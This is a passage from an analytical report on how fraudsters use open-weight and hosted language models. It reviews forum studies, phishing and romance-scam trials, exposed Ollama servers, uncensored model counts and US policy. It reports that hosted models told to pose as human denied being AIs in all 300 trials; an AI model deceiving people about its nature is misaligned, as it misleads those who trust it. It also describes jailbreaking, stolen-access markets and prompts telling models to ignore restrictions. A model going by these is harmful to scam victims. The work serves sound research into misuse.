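Several vendors support at least part of the first account. Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* says that uncensored services lower the technical barrier to cybercrime. Positive Technologies and ITMO make a similar argument about open weights in general, estimating that open models match closed ones on hacking tasks after 5 to 13 months. ReliaQuest, which sells attack detection, reports that criminals can't reliably get around the restrictions on Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. Antipov (2026) writes in *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini* that the company sees criminals moving to uncensored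 open models, which are weaker but more predictable.

Halcyon, which sells protection against ransomware, examined about 4,000 price-list entries from Telegram channels, forums and criminal markets. Jailbroken and stolen AI services made up most of the offers and were the cheapest, starting at ten cents for a stolen ChatGPT account (Muncaster, 2026, in *Infosecurity Europe*). Halcyon also counted 38 posts about AI tools in December and 1,486 in February. The starting figure is too low for the increase to be taken as a trend, and the count doesn't measure sales.

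Google's threat analysts found access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for sale at discounts of up to 97%, according to iFeng's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026). At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6, less than MessiahGPT costs. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider bans the account. Google sells both AI models and security services, so it has an interest in presenting stolen access as a serious problem. In *AI-as-a-service*, Sandle (2026) likewise describes a criminal economy in which people share tools, prompts and access but rarely develop models.

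Stolen accounts also weaken the effect of bans in Musser's cost model. In the earlier example, where the open model was slightly worse than the hosted one, each ban cost the operator $6.84, and the operator left the hosted model once bans reached one in 1,350 outputs. If a replacement account instead costs ten cents and two minutes of a worker's time, a ban costs 28 cents, and the operator stays until about one output in 56 leads to a ban. As long as accounts are this cheap, a criminal who wants the better model has little reason to run a local one.

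### What forum users discuss

Hughes and colleagues, who work at three British universities and don't sell security products, tested such claims against forum discussions. They searched their collection of cybercrime forum posts for a broad list of AI-related words and found 97,895 matching threads from November 2022 to December 2025. They read 3,203 of these closely, and one researcher also went through more than 20,000 further discussions. They later extended the search to July 2026.

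Interest in criminal chatbots came in waves and declined after early 2024. Even WormGPT never appeared in 25 or more threads at a time. Most people who wrote about these chatbots wanted free access or speculated about the future. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had successfully used them to learn or to build working tools.

Forum users then turned to jailbreaking mainstream models, but by late 2024 they were complaining that most methods stopped working within a week. Some began sharing jailbreaks for open models instead. A jailbreak that works on a downloaded copy keeps working, but users found these models slower, much less capable and demanding to run.

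Like ReliaQuest, Hughes and colleagues report that restrictions on hosted models push criminals towards open ones, which work less well, and conclude that the restrictions hinder attackers. They add that the restrictions make it harder for beginners to use AI for cybercrime at scale.

The lower quality of open models protects people from novice hackers more than from novice fraudsters. Most discussions of quality concern programming, where a weak model produces code that fails and a beginner can't repair it. But a small local model already writes well enough for a novice fraudster who needs a fake invoice reminder.

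Forum posts partly support this distinction. Hughes and colleagues found the most active use of AI in low-profit schemes such as spam websites, social media bots and romance scams. One user reported that others had given a local model a false profile and let it answer messages by itself, but said that a complicated question would expose it. Most of the working methods still took a lot of manual work.

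A second forum study, *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), examined discussions of fraud on Dread, a dark-web forum. It found about nine times as many mentions of general-purpose models as of criminal brands such as WormGPT and FraudGPT (968 against 109). But the general-purpose category includes the open-weight models Llama and Vicuna alongside ChatGPT and Claude, so the ratio can't show whether fraudsters prefer hosted models to open-weight ones.

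Europol's annual cybercrime assessment, *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), calls the dark web an important hub for malicious language models and says criminals can tailor them with malware samples or guides to fraud. Its chapter on fraud, however, reports that criminals "frequently rely on public, jailbroken LLMs". Europol attributes this claim to industry intelligence, so the claim may not be independent of the vendors' reports. The assessment gives no prices, customer numbers or victims for criminal chatbots. Europol has no product to sell, but it uses the report to argue for more investment in police AI and better access to companies' data.

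Stolen and jailbroken access to hosted models probably dominates the trade, but it may not dominate use. Hughes and colleagues argue that if criminals had found a really useful application of AI, a market for related tools and services would have appeared on the forums. This argument works well for hosted models, which require accounts. It is weaker for open models, because someone who downloads a free model has nothing to buy and no account to replace.

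The forums also leave out much of organised fraud. Hughes and colleagues studied sites that anyone can join, and they acknowledge that closed groups may behave differently or have moved to Telegram and Discord. A fraud company with its own technician could run a local model for years without posting about it or appearing on any seller's customer list.

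## Trials of AI-written scams on real people

SlashNext never tested WormGPT's invoice email on recipients, but other researchers have sent AI-written scam emails to volunteers and employees, and one team had an AI pose as a new friend for a week. People often fell for the messages. However, most of the trials used hosted models much stronger than GPT-3, and all of them ended before anyone sent money.

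Some studies only ask people to rate scam emails, because sending the emails to unsuspecting targets raises ethical problems. For this reason, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared ratings of AI-written and real phishing emails. Ratings are weaker evidence than clicks, since someone asked to judge an email reads it more carefully than someone clearing an inbox.

### Claude against human experts

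Spear phishing is phishing tailored to its recipient. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 101 people, mostly students and university staff. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of email and counted who clicked the link.

| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
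| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| One email by human experts, sent to the whole group | 54% |
| A separate email for each person, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54% |
| The same, with a person checking and correcting | 56% |

Before Claude wrote anything, a program built on GPT-4o searched the web for each person and compiled a profile. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%.

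With about 25 people in each group, the percentages amount to three clicks on the ordinary email and 13 or 14 on each of the others. That gap is too large to put down to chance, but the true rate for Claude's emails could be from about 35% to 71%, so the trial was too small to show whether they did better or worse than the experts'.

The experts had also written only one email, which offered research assistant positions and set a deadline. Claude's emails referred to each person's own work but did no better. Heiding and colleagues note that the experts' offer suited a university audience and would work less well on a more mixed one.

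These rates are probably higher than a criminal would get. Participants had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails" for a $5 gift card, and had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field. However, only 60 of the 101 claimed the gift card within a week or clicked, so some of the others may never have seen the email. The university's ethics board reviewed the study, and the team explained the deception to all participants afterwards.

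Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI has caught up with human experts within a year. In an earlier trial with 112 people, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 30% to 44% clicked on GPT-4's emails and 69% to 79% clicked on emails that people wrote using expert rules. However, the click rate for human-written emails was also much lower in the later trial, which explains part of the catching up.

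### Local models at a German university

The best evidence on open-weight models comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig. The language models used to personalise emails all ran locally. Llama 3.2 3B and DeepSeek-R1 14B turned public web pages into profiles, and a fine-tuned version of Microsoft's Phi-4 14B wrote the emails. For comparison, a senior researcher who specialises in phishing wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, with the same information and seven minutes for each.

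| Email | Delivered | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by local models | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by the researcher | 99 | 24.2% |
| Same text for everyone, by GPT-4o | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Same text for everyone, by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues report a rate of 10.0% for the local models, but they divided by emails sent for that rate and by emails delivered for the others.

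The team concludes that personalisation almost triples the click rate, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because every personalised email went to an employee with some information online, while most of the standard ones went to employees with none. The team also sent standard emails to 600 employees with an online presence. Of the 547 who received one, 32 clicked, or 5.9%. The click rate for the local models' emails was 1.8 times as high. The emails' subjects may explain part of this gap, since the personalised emails were mostly about conferences and collaborations, and the standard ones were a survey and a password reset.

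More information about the employees did not help the models write more effective emails. Employees with the most material online clicked on 6.3% of the personalised emails, hardly more than the 5.5% click rate for the standard ones. When given a long profile, the models tended to paraphrase it and stray from the details that would have made the email convincing.

The researcher's emails did more than twice as well as the models', but they went to only 99 people, so their true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%. Czybik and colleagues also tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, and it produced better profiles than the local models. A hosted model's advantage here may therefore lie more in sorting facts about the target than in writing the email.

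The university warned employees a week in advance that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the click rates. Nobody could opt out because the exercise was part of mandatory security training, but the staff council had approved it and the researchers recorded clicks without names. The researchers read every email before sending it and removed four. They had arranged for the spam filter to let the emails through, but when they tested 3,949 of them against the filter, it flagged only one.

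A 10% click rate isn't high in itself. Employees of a large organisation clicked on 12.5% of the 192,840 simulated phishing emails it sent them between 2016 and early 2020, before GPT-3 existed, according to *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026). Rates depend so heavily on the audience and the pretext that only comparisons within one trial mean much. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) found in a university trial with about 9,000 recipients that AI-written emails could match human-written ones, according to Czybik and colleagues' summary.

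### Older adults

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters journalists to test AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California. They recruited the volunteers through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club. Each person received one to three emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked on one.

Eight of those clicks came from the 91 emails written by Meta's models, three from the 83 by xAI's Grok and one from the 22 by Claude. Nobody clicked on the 40 by DeepSeek or the 33 by OpenAI's GPT. There are too few clicks to rank the models, especially as the emails used different pretexts.

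The trial showed that AI-written phishing can deceive older people, but it did not measure marginal risk because it had no human-written emails for comparison. An ethics board approved the trial. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study of emails, and anyone who clicked saw an explanation at once. One volunteer, an 85-year-old retired doctor, told the researchers he had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

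### A week with a false friend

Romance scammers spend weeks gaining a victim's trust before they mention an investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI could build that trust. For seven days, 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two strangers, without being told that one was an AI. The AI ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o for summaries and as a backup. On the last day, both strangers asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

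Ten volunteers (46%) installed the AI's app, and four (18%) installed the human's. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more than the human, and one called it "a very good listener". They sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages.

The human partners were a weak benchmark. They were university staff who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their ordinary jobs, whereas a real scammer has months of practice and often faces violence for missing a quota. The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, which could explain part of the six-person gap. The volunteers also had to chat with both partners for at least 15 minutes a day, while a real victim can stop replying.

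After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The signs may instead have been visible all week, but most people hadn't thought to look for them. If so, the method should become less effective as people get used to chatbots.

The study needed more safeguards than an email trial because participants could become attached to someone who didn't exist. An ethics board approved the deception on condition that the chats stayed platonic and text-only. The team screened volunteers for distress, read the chats twice a day and let people delete their data after the debriefing.

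### What a small local model could do

| Trial | Models behind the messages | Hosted or downloadable |
|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | GPT-4 | Hosted |
| Heiding and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Hosted |
| Heiding and Lermen | Models from Meta, xAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI | Mixed; Meta and DeepSeek publish weights |
| Gressel and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Hosted |
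| Czybik and colleagues | Phi-4 14B, DeepSeek-R1 14B, Llama 3.2 3B | Downloadable, run locally |

None of these trials used a model as weak as GPT-3. Even Phi-4, which is small enough to run on a gaming computer, follows instructions far better than GPT-3 did.

The results for standard emails almost certainly apply to a GPT-3-level model too. The experts' research offer is a short, polite text that such a model could have written, and a fraudster could also have copied a similar offer from a real university. At Braunschweig, GPT-4o's standard email did no better than the human-written one.

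Personalised emails are harder because the model has to find the right person on a cluttered web page, choose a suitable sender and return the answer in a form that software can use. Small models failed at some of this until the team fine-tuned one on examples generated by GPT-4o. The team also cut web pages off at 4,096 tokens (word fragments), twice what GPT-3 could process at once. A GPT-3-level model would probably need a person to do the research. A 14-billion-parameter model from 2025 can do the research itself, but it has less than half the success rate of a skilled human.

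Nobody seems to have run a blinded, week-long trial with a local model, so it is unknown whether one could hold such a conversation. The AI partner in Gressel and colleagues' trial sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, and people accepted its excuses. This suggests people might tolerate many of a weaker model's mistakes. But a weaker model would make them more often, and a victim about to send their savings has more reason to be suspicious than a volunteer asked to install an app.

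Safeguards on hosted models did little in these tests, so evading them is a weak reason to use a local model for romance scams, though a provider's account records can still expose a scammer. Gressel and colleagues instructed three hosted models to pose as human, then asked them whether they were AIs. The models denied it all 300 times. Three widely used content filters also failed to recognise 250 invented romance-scam dialogues as scams, because the messages were friendly and contained nothing objectionable.

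Scam companies already use hosted models. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around romance-scam operations, many of them trafficking victims. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mostly to translate, polish or draft messages. Managers told staff to avoid Chinese models because they feared government surveillance. An open-weight Chinese model running on the company's own computers would not send data to China, so the managers were evidently thinking of AI as an online service.

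### What cheaper emails are worth

Heiding and colleagues also estimated how much a phisher earns per hour:

$$\text{profit per hour} = \frac{pqm - C}{t} - w$$

Here p is the share of recipients who click, q the share of clicks that lead to a payment, m the payment, C the cost of running the model and sending the email, t the hours of work per email and w the hourly wage the phisher could earn elsewhere. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), sets m at $136, w at the global average of $2.25 and q at 2.35%, the rate at which visitors to legitimate websites become customers. With these values, fully automated emails earn $98 an hour and expert ones $1.20.

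Most of that gap comes from t, the time spent per recipient. The calculation counts half an hour of the experts' time for every recipient, although in the trial they wrote one email for about 25 people. If that half hour is divided among the 25, the experts earn roughly $80 an hour. Automation therefore adds much more profit when every target needs a different email than when one email suits a whole group.

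The click rates from Braunschweig lead to a different estimate of what local models add. At the same values for q and m, each click is worth $3.20. The table assumes costs of one cent to send an email, three cents per email for the local models, as Czybik and colleagues calculated, and $2.25 an hour for the human writer.

| Email | Clicks | Cost per email | Profit per email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a person | 24.2% | $0.27 | $0.50 |
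| Personalised by local models | 10.4% | $0.04 | $0.29 |
| Same text for everyone | 5.9% | $0.01 | $0.18 |

At that wage, a human writer still gives a better return per address. Local models give the better return once the writer costs more than about $4 an hour, as someone with the Braunschweig researcher's skill certainly would. One rented graphics processor can also write a thousand emails in about 12 hours, compared with 117 hours for a person. Local models are therefore most useful to a fraudster who has a long list of targets and no good writers.

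The weakest number is q, the share of clicks that end in a theft, because Heiding and colleagues had no data on it. They also leave out the work of turning a click into money. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, 3% of recipients entered a password on the fake page, but a thief would still have to get into an account and move money out of it.

### When payment is the limit

In scams that depend on conversation, most of the labour comes after the victim replies. In one Myanmar operation with about 300 staff, Gressel and colleagues found that 87% worked on making contact and building trust. The profit of such a scam is roughly

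$$\text{profit} = s \cdot \min(NrvL,\ K) - N(c + rhw)$$

The gang sends N messages at a cost of c each. A share r of the recipients reply, and each conversation takes h hours of typing at wage w. Of those who reply, a share v pay, and they lose L each. K is the most that the gang's bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets can take in before somebody blocks them, and s is the share left after paying the money launderers.

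A hypothetical small gang sends 100,000 messages at a cent each. One person in a hundred replies, each conversation takes ten hours, and one conversation in a hundred ends with a payment of $5,000. The gang keeps half of each payment and pays its typists $2.25 an hour. All of these figures except the wage are invented to show how costs and income combine.

| Situation | Money kept | Typing | Messages | Profit |
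|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do all the typing | $25,000 | $22,500 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| A model does nine tenths of it | $25,000 | $2,250 | $1,000 | $21,750 |
| Twice the messages, and the accounts can take the money | $50,000 | $4,500 | $2,000 | $43,500 |
| Twice the messages, but the accounts can take only $50,000 | $25,000 | $4,500 | $2,000 | $18,500 |

If a language model persuades as well as human typists and costs almost nothing to run, it can turn a barely profitable scam into a solidly profitable one. But once the accounts that receive the money can take no more, extra conversations only add costs. The gang would then gain more from a new way to receive money than from a better model.

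Cheap text also matters less when victims lose a lot. The FBI received 72,984 complaints about investment scams in 2025, with losses of $8.6 billion, an average of about $118,000 per complaint. If each of the gang's ten victims lost that much, the gang would keep $590,000, and replacing nine tenths of the typing would raise its profit by less than 4%. The average is probably too high for scams in general, because people are more likely to report a large loss than a small one.

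It is hard to say how often the difficulty of collecting payment limits scams. The retired doctor's bank stopped one transfer, and Europol describes fraudsters continually opening accounts at online banks with quick sign-up, which suggests that the accounts don't last long. But Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency has passed through accounts linked to romance scams in four years. The largest syndicates can evidently move a great deal of money, so the difficulty probably affects small gangs most.

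Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main obstacle to automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a hosted model. Prices have fallen since those interviews, and a local model has no usage fees, so cost may be becoming less of an obstacle. The insiders also said that experienced staff always take over when it is time to get the money, and Gressel and colleagues expect this to continue.

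### Official losses

The FBI's annual internet crime report, the most detailed official count, put victims' reported losses at $20.877 billion for 2025, up 26% from the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that complaints rose from 859,532 to 1,008,597. The average loss per complaint rose by only about 7%, so most of the increase in losses came from more people reporting.

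| Category, 2025 | Reported losses |
|---|---|
| All fraud carried out online | $17.7 billion |
| Investment scams | $8.6 billion |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2.1 billion |
| Fraud involving cryptocurrency (overlaps with the others) | $11.3 billion |
| Complaints that mention AI (overlaps with the others) | $0.9 billion |

The figures for business email compromise and fake support come from ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Europol calls fraud the fastest-growing area of organised crime, but its chapter on fraud gives no total for losses in the European Union.

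The FBI counted AI-enabled scams separately for the first time, recording 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, about 4% of all reported losses (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). The FBI thinks the true figure may be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That is likely, because victims who receive a well-written email usually don't know what wrote it. The category also includes cloned voices, forged identity documents and fake videos, and it doesn't separate hosted models from open-weight ones, so the losses caused by local text models can't be calculated from these figures.

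Phishing complaints also fell after 2023, when good open models reached home computers. Heiding and colleagues count about 115,000 complaints in 2019 and 300,000 in 2023, and the FBI received 191,561 in 2025, when phishing was still the most common type of complaint. If cheap text from local models were driving the losses, complaints should have risen. This is only weak evidence against an effect, since most people who get a phishing email don't report it, and a successful one may be recorded as business email compromise or a stolen investment.

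Cryptocurrency accounts for more of the recent growth in losses. Losses in cases that involved it rose from $9.2 billion to $11.3 billion in a year, according to CU Times' *New FBI report shows internet crimes continued to soar in 2025* (2026). That $2.1 billion rise is about half of the total increase, and it includes a rise from $246 million to $389 million in losses through cryptocurrency cash machines. Cryptocurrency makes it easier to collect money from victims, whether a person or an AI writes the messages.

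Fraudsters have also become better at reaching people. Europol describes a network of seven Latvians who rented out 1,200 devices holding 40,000 SIM cards, which customers used to open more than 49 million online accounts. It also blames advertisements on large social networks for much of the investment fraud in Europe. The SIM card rentals and the advertisements would have increased losses even if no one had published a model's weights.

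## A count of open models on exposed servers

Crime statistics and AI companies' records do not show how people use local models, but outsiders can observe some of these models directly because their owners have left them reachable over the internet. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys published the results of a 293-day search for machines running these exposed models, which found 175,108 machines in 130 countries. The search is one of the few direct observations of local models in operation, but it is much better evidence of what people install than of what they do with it.

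### How researchers find a local model

Many people run local models with Ollama, a free program that loads a model and passes requests to it. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on and does not require a password. An owner who changes the first setting to reach the model from a phone or share it with colleagues may end up letting anyone on the internet use it. A computer that is open in this way is called an exposed server.

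Censys continually contacts internet addresses and records which programs reply. An Ollama server lists the models it holds and sometimes reveals the owner's standing instructions to them, such as to act as a shop assistant. The researchers could learn this without seeing anything the owner had asked the server to write.

### 175,108 servers, but not all at once

*Silent Brothers*, the researchers' own report from SentinelOne's SentinelLABS team, shows that 36% of the servers appeared only once in the 293 days. Another 13%, or about 23,000, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for 76% of all sightings. The total of 175,108 is cumulative, so a server that was online for an afternoon counts as much as one that ran for the whole period.

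Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found far fewer exposed servers, 21,100, on a single day in September 2025. More than half were in one of Amazon's networks, and most of those seemed to be running at least 49 services at once, which few real users would do. Censys concluded that many were honeypots, decoys that security researchers put online to record attackers. It removed the suspicious servers and asked the models on the rest two harmless questions.

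| Servers | Number |
|---|---|
| Seen at least once in 293 days | 175,108 |
| Seen more than 100 times in that period | about 23,000 |
| Seen on one day in September 2025 | 21,100 |
| Seen that day, without likely decoys | 10,600 |
| Answered at least one question | 1,500 |

SentinelLABS does not mention removing decoys, so its total may include a good many.

On the other hand, Ollama is only one of several programs for running local models. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, looked for 15 such tools in April 2025 and found 320,102 exposed services, 155,423 of them running Ollama. The total includes image generators and general programming tools, so it is not a count of language models. Their Ollama figure is seven times Censys's one-day count, probably because they used a search engine for internet-connected devices, which may list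 machines that have since gone offline.

Meta's Llama was the most common model family in the 293-day search, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of servers, and 72% of the model versions that SentinelLABS recorded were compressed to four-bit weights. Models of that size with four-bit weights fit on a gaming graphics card, and most of them write better than GPT-3 did.

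### A share of a share

The most quoted percentages come from a Reuters article, which Carrier Management republished. The researchers could read the standing instructions of roughly a quarter of the models they observed, and they judged that 7.5% of that quarter could enable harmful activity. For every 10,000 models observed, that is about 2,500 with readable instructions, of which about 190 were judged capable of enabling harm.

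| Models | Number | Share of all models |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions not readable | 7,500 | 75% |
| Readable and not judged harmful | 2,312 | 23.1% |
| Readable and judged potentially harmful | 188 | 1.9% |

The researchers therefore found potentially harmful instructions in about 1.9% of all models. Applying the 7.5% to every model would give a figure four times as high. That would be a fair estimate if the unreadable models resembled the readable ones, but nobody knows whether they do. Some owners presumably never wrote any instructions. Neither percentage can be multiplied by 175,108 to estimate the number of models with such instructions, because 175,108 is the number of servers, and a server often holds two or three models.

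Reuters also reports "hundreds" of cases in which someone had explicitly removed the safeguards. SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers, or about one in 870, with standard instructions for the model to ignore its restrictions. The true number of servers with safeguards removed is probably higher, since most instructions were unreadable and a model with altered weights doesn't need such instructions. But these instructions leave the refusal training in place, so models on some of the 201 servers may still have refused harmful requests.

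The harmful uses the researchers considered included hacking, hate speech, gore, child sexual abuse material and fraud. Reuters does not say how many of the instructions concerned fraud, so the share relevant to scams is smaller than 1.9% by an unknown amount.

The researchers found thousands of servers that hackers could exploit, but some readers took the study as proof of widespread crime. OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, states that hackers are exploiting thousands of these models for scams and disinformation. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne did tell Reuters that some of the use was "obviously criminal". A few of the instructions may well justify that description, but they can't show how often anyone acted on them.

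The answers were mostly mundane. When Censys asked models what their instructions were, the most common reply, at 9%, was DeepSeek-R1's standard greeting. Other replies offered help with algebra. A separate question about the models' purpose found a scripture bot and several bots meant for mental health. Asking models for their instructions is less reliable than reading the instructions directly, because the answers can be made up. One reply described the prompt as a question about choosing a career.

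### Who leaves a server open

A fraudster with a local model has no reason to let strangers use it. If the model runs on a laptop and accepts requests only from that laptop, a scan won't find it. Even CopyCop's operators, who were careless about much else, had a login page on their chat program. Criminals sometimes make mistakes, and WormGPT's makers left their chatbot unprotected. But hobbyists, students and researchers have less to hide and probably leave their servers open more often, so a scan under-represents serious offenders.

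A scan can also overcount offenders, because someone who writes violent fiction or tests how models respond to abuse may give a model the same instructions as a criminal would.

Suppose that a million people run local models and 1,000 of them are fraudsters. Suppose also that one in 20 ordinary users leaves a server open, but only one in 200 fraudsters does. A scan then finds 49,950 ordinary users and five fraudsters, which makes fraudsters look ten times rarer than they are. If 2% of the ordinary users on those servers have instructions that look harmful, and all five fraudsters do, the researchers will flag 1,004 servers. That is almost exactly the true number of fraudsters, but 999 of the flagged servers belong to ordinary users. These numbers are invented, and different ones would make the flagged total much too high or much too low.

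Researchers can't easily check by asking the owners, because many are hard to identify. SentinelLABS could not tell what kind of network 16% to 19% of the servers were on, depending on the classification method. Many of the others were on home or office broadband, where an outsider can see the server's IP address but not who owns it.

### Strangers on the server

The owner of an exposed server may mean no harm but unknowingly help a fraudster. Anyone who finds the server can send it requests, and the owner pays for the electricity or the rented machine.

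People are looking for such servers. Didier Stevens, who monitors decoys for the SANS Internet Storm Center, noticed that visitors kept asking the same easy question. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, explains that visitors ask the question in his title to find working models, which they may want to use rather than attack. The security company GreyNoise recorded 91,403 sessions on its decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026, though some were attempts to break in. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, describe a group that found exposed AI servers, checked that they worked and sold access to them.

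The search continued after the January study. Zenity Labs recorded tens of thousands of probes between February and June 2026, but they came from only hundreds of internet addresses, so the number of sessions greatly overstates the number of people involved. Most of the published figures also concern people checking whether a model works, which comes before any scam.

A stranger's server is worth little to a fraudster who already has a decent computer, because running the model is only a small part of the cost in Musser's calculation. A fraudster with an old laptop gains more, since the alternative might be a subscription to a criminal chatbot. But the supply is unreliable. Only about 5,000 servers are both highly capable and online most of the time, with an average uptime of 87%. The owner can also record every request, as people who run decoy servers do.

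SentinelLABS also warns that strangers could hide behind the server owner's identity. Websites tend to trust home internet addresses more than those of data centres, so they are less likely to block traffic that seems to come from a household. This matters little for ordinary text, because a fraudster who uses somebody's server to write an invoice email still has to send it from their own account, and the recipient's email service receives no traffic from the server.

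The danger is greater if the model can act, for example by opening web pages or running programs. More than 48% of the servers advertised "tool-calling", the ability to request such actions. That label describes the model and does not prove that the owner has connected any tools to it. If the owner has, a stranger might be able to read the owner's files or act from the owner's internet address, in which case investigators would trace the activity to the owner.

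### Counting uncensored models

Another way to estimate misuse is to count the uncensored models that people have published. In May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported over 6,000 on the download site Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. That count includes only models altered with one popular technique. Two earlier counts from the same site were higher because their definitions were broader.

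*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched model names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored", but also "roleplay". *Consiglieres in the Shadow* trained a program to infer from a model's description and ancestry whether the model had working safeguards. Its count includes models that were never trained to refuse.

| Source | Date | What counts as uncensored | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
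| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | July 2025 | No effective safeguards | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Matches a list of keywords | 8,608 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Altered with one technique | over 6,000 |

Many of the entries are copies, because people often republish the same altered model in several compressed sizes. One account hosted 1,593 of Sokhansanj's 8,608 entries. Software has also made altering models much easier since 2024, which may explain more of the tenfold rise NPR reports than growing demand does.

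The altered models do refuse less. Sokhansanj tested 20 of them with 50 harmful requests, and on average they complied with 80%, compared with 19% for five unaltered models. In the *Consiglieres* tests, uncensored models answered 79% of fraud and deception requests, compared with 25% for the others, and 81% of political campaigning requests, compared with 22%. But a propagandist may not need an altered model, since the small, unaltered Mistral models that Quelle and colleagues tested complied with most requests for state propaganda. For propaganda, altered models therefore probably add little risk.

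### Downloads and legitimate uses

Download figures are also an imperfect measure of use, though they seem better than the number of models. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of the models in his survey. One ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Hugging Face doesn't publish how many people are behind a total, and someone who rents a new machine every day may download the same file each time. The figures also leave out copies that people share or get from other sites.

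*Consiglieres in the Shadow* defines "uncensored" broadly, which makes its download counts less informative. The most downloaded model on its list, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral's original 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. Mistral released this ordinary base model without refusal training so that others could build on it. Seven of the ten most downloaded models on the list are standard releases from Mistral or EleutherAI, and these seven account for about 40% of all the downloads.

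People also have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that such models help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, said police can use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Standard models sometimes refuse innocent requests, which annoys ordinary users. The developer of one tool for removing refusals objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable.

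Much of the known demand has little to do with fraud or propaganda. *Consiglieres* found 52 web applications and 229 open-source applications that ran on uncensored models. It studied four kinds of abuse, chosen from what these applications offered: sexual role-play, sexual stories, help with hacking, and malicious code. Some of this is serious crime, including sexual material involving children, but scams and influence operations were not among the four. One application reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month.

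NPR's only example involving fraud is a forum user who wanted to make scam calls with AI. Another user pointed them to a tool for removing a model's refusals. Nobody knows whether the calls took place. Casper and colleagues describe the spread, use and effects of open-weight models as hard to track. Fraud is especially hard to track because it takes so few downloads. A scam company could copy one file to every computer in its office and use it for years, and Hugging Face would count only one download.

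## Rules for releasing weights and defences after release

Governments have had to decide on rules for open weights without knowing how often people misuse them. In October 2023, US President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study the question, and its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) advised the government to leave releases unrestricted for now and to monitor open models closely enough to act later. Later action can't recall the GPT-3-level models people already have, so protection against their misuse depends on defences that work after release.

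### Why the Commerce Department chose monitoring

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with hosted models, and greater than with older technology or smaller AI models. It also had to add to the risk from weights already released, because a new rule can affect only future releases.

By these standards, a model's ability to write a fake invoice email hardly counts, because most hosted models will write one, a fraudster can adapt an old template, and anyone can already download a model that does it well. NTIA's remit also excluded models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, such as GPT-J and the smallest Llama 3. NTIA called this a limitation because newer small models can match older large ones.

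NTIA thought that, in the near term, open weights might help cyber attackers most with phishing and similar deception, though hackers may not bother to change methods that already work. It found the evidence on disinformation mixed. Propagandists were already using open models, but some researchers argued that the cost of writing did not hold campaigns back. Much depended on whether more text would overwhelm the platforms' moderators, which nobody had shown. NTIA also pointed out that state-backed hackers had used ChatGPT when they could have downloaded an open model.

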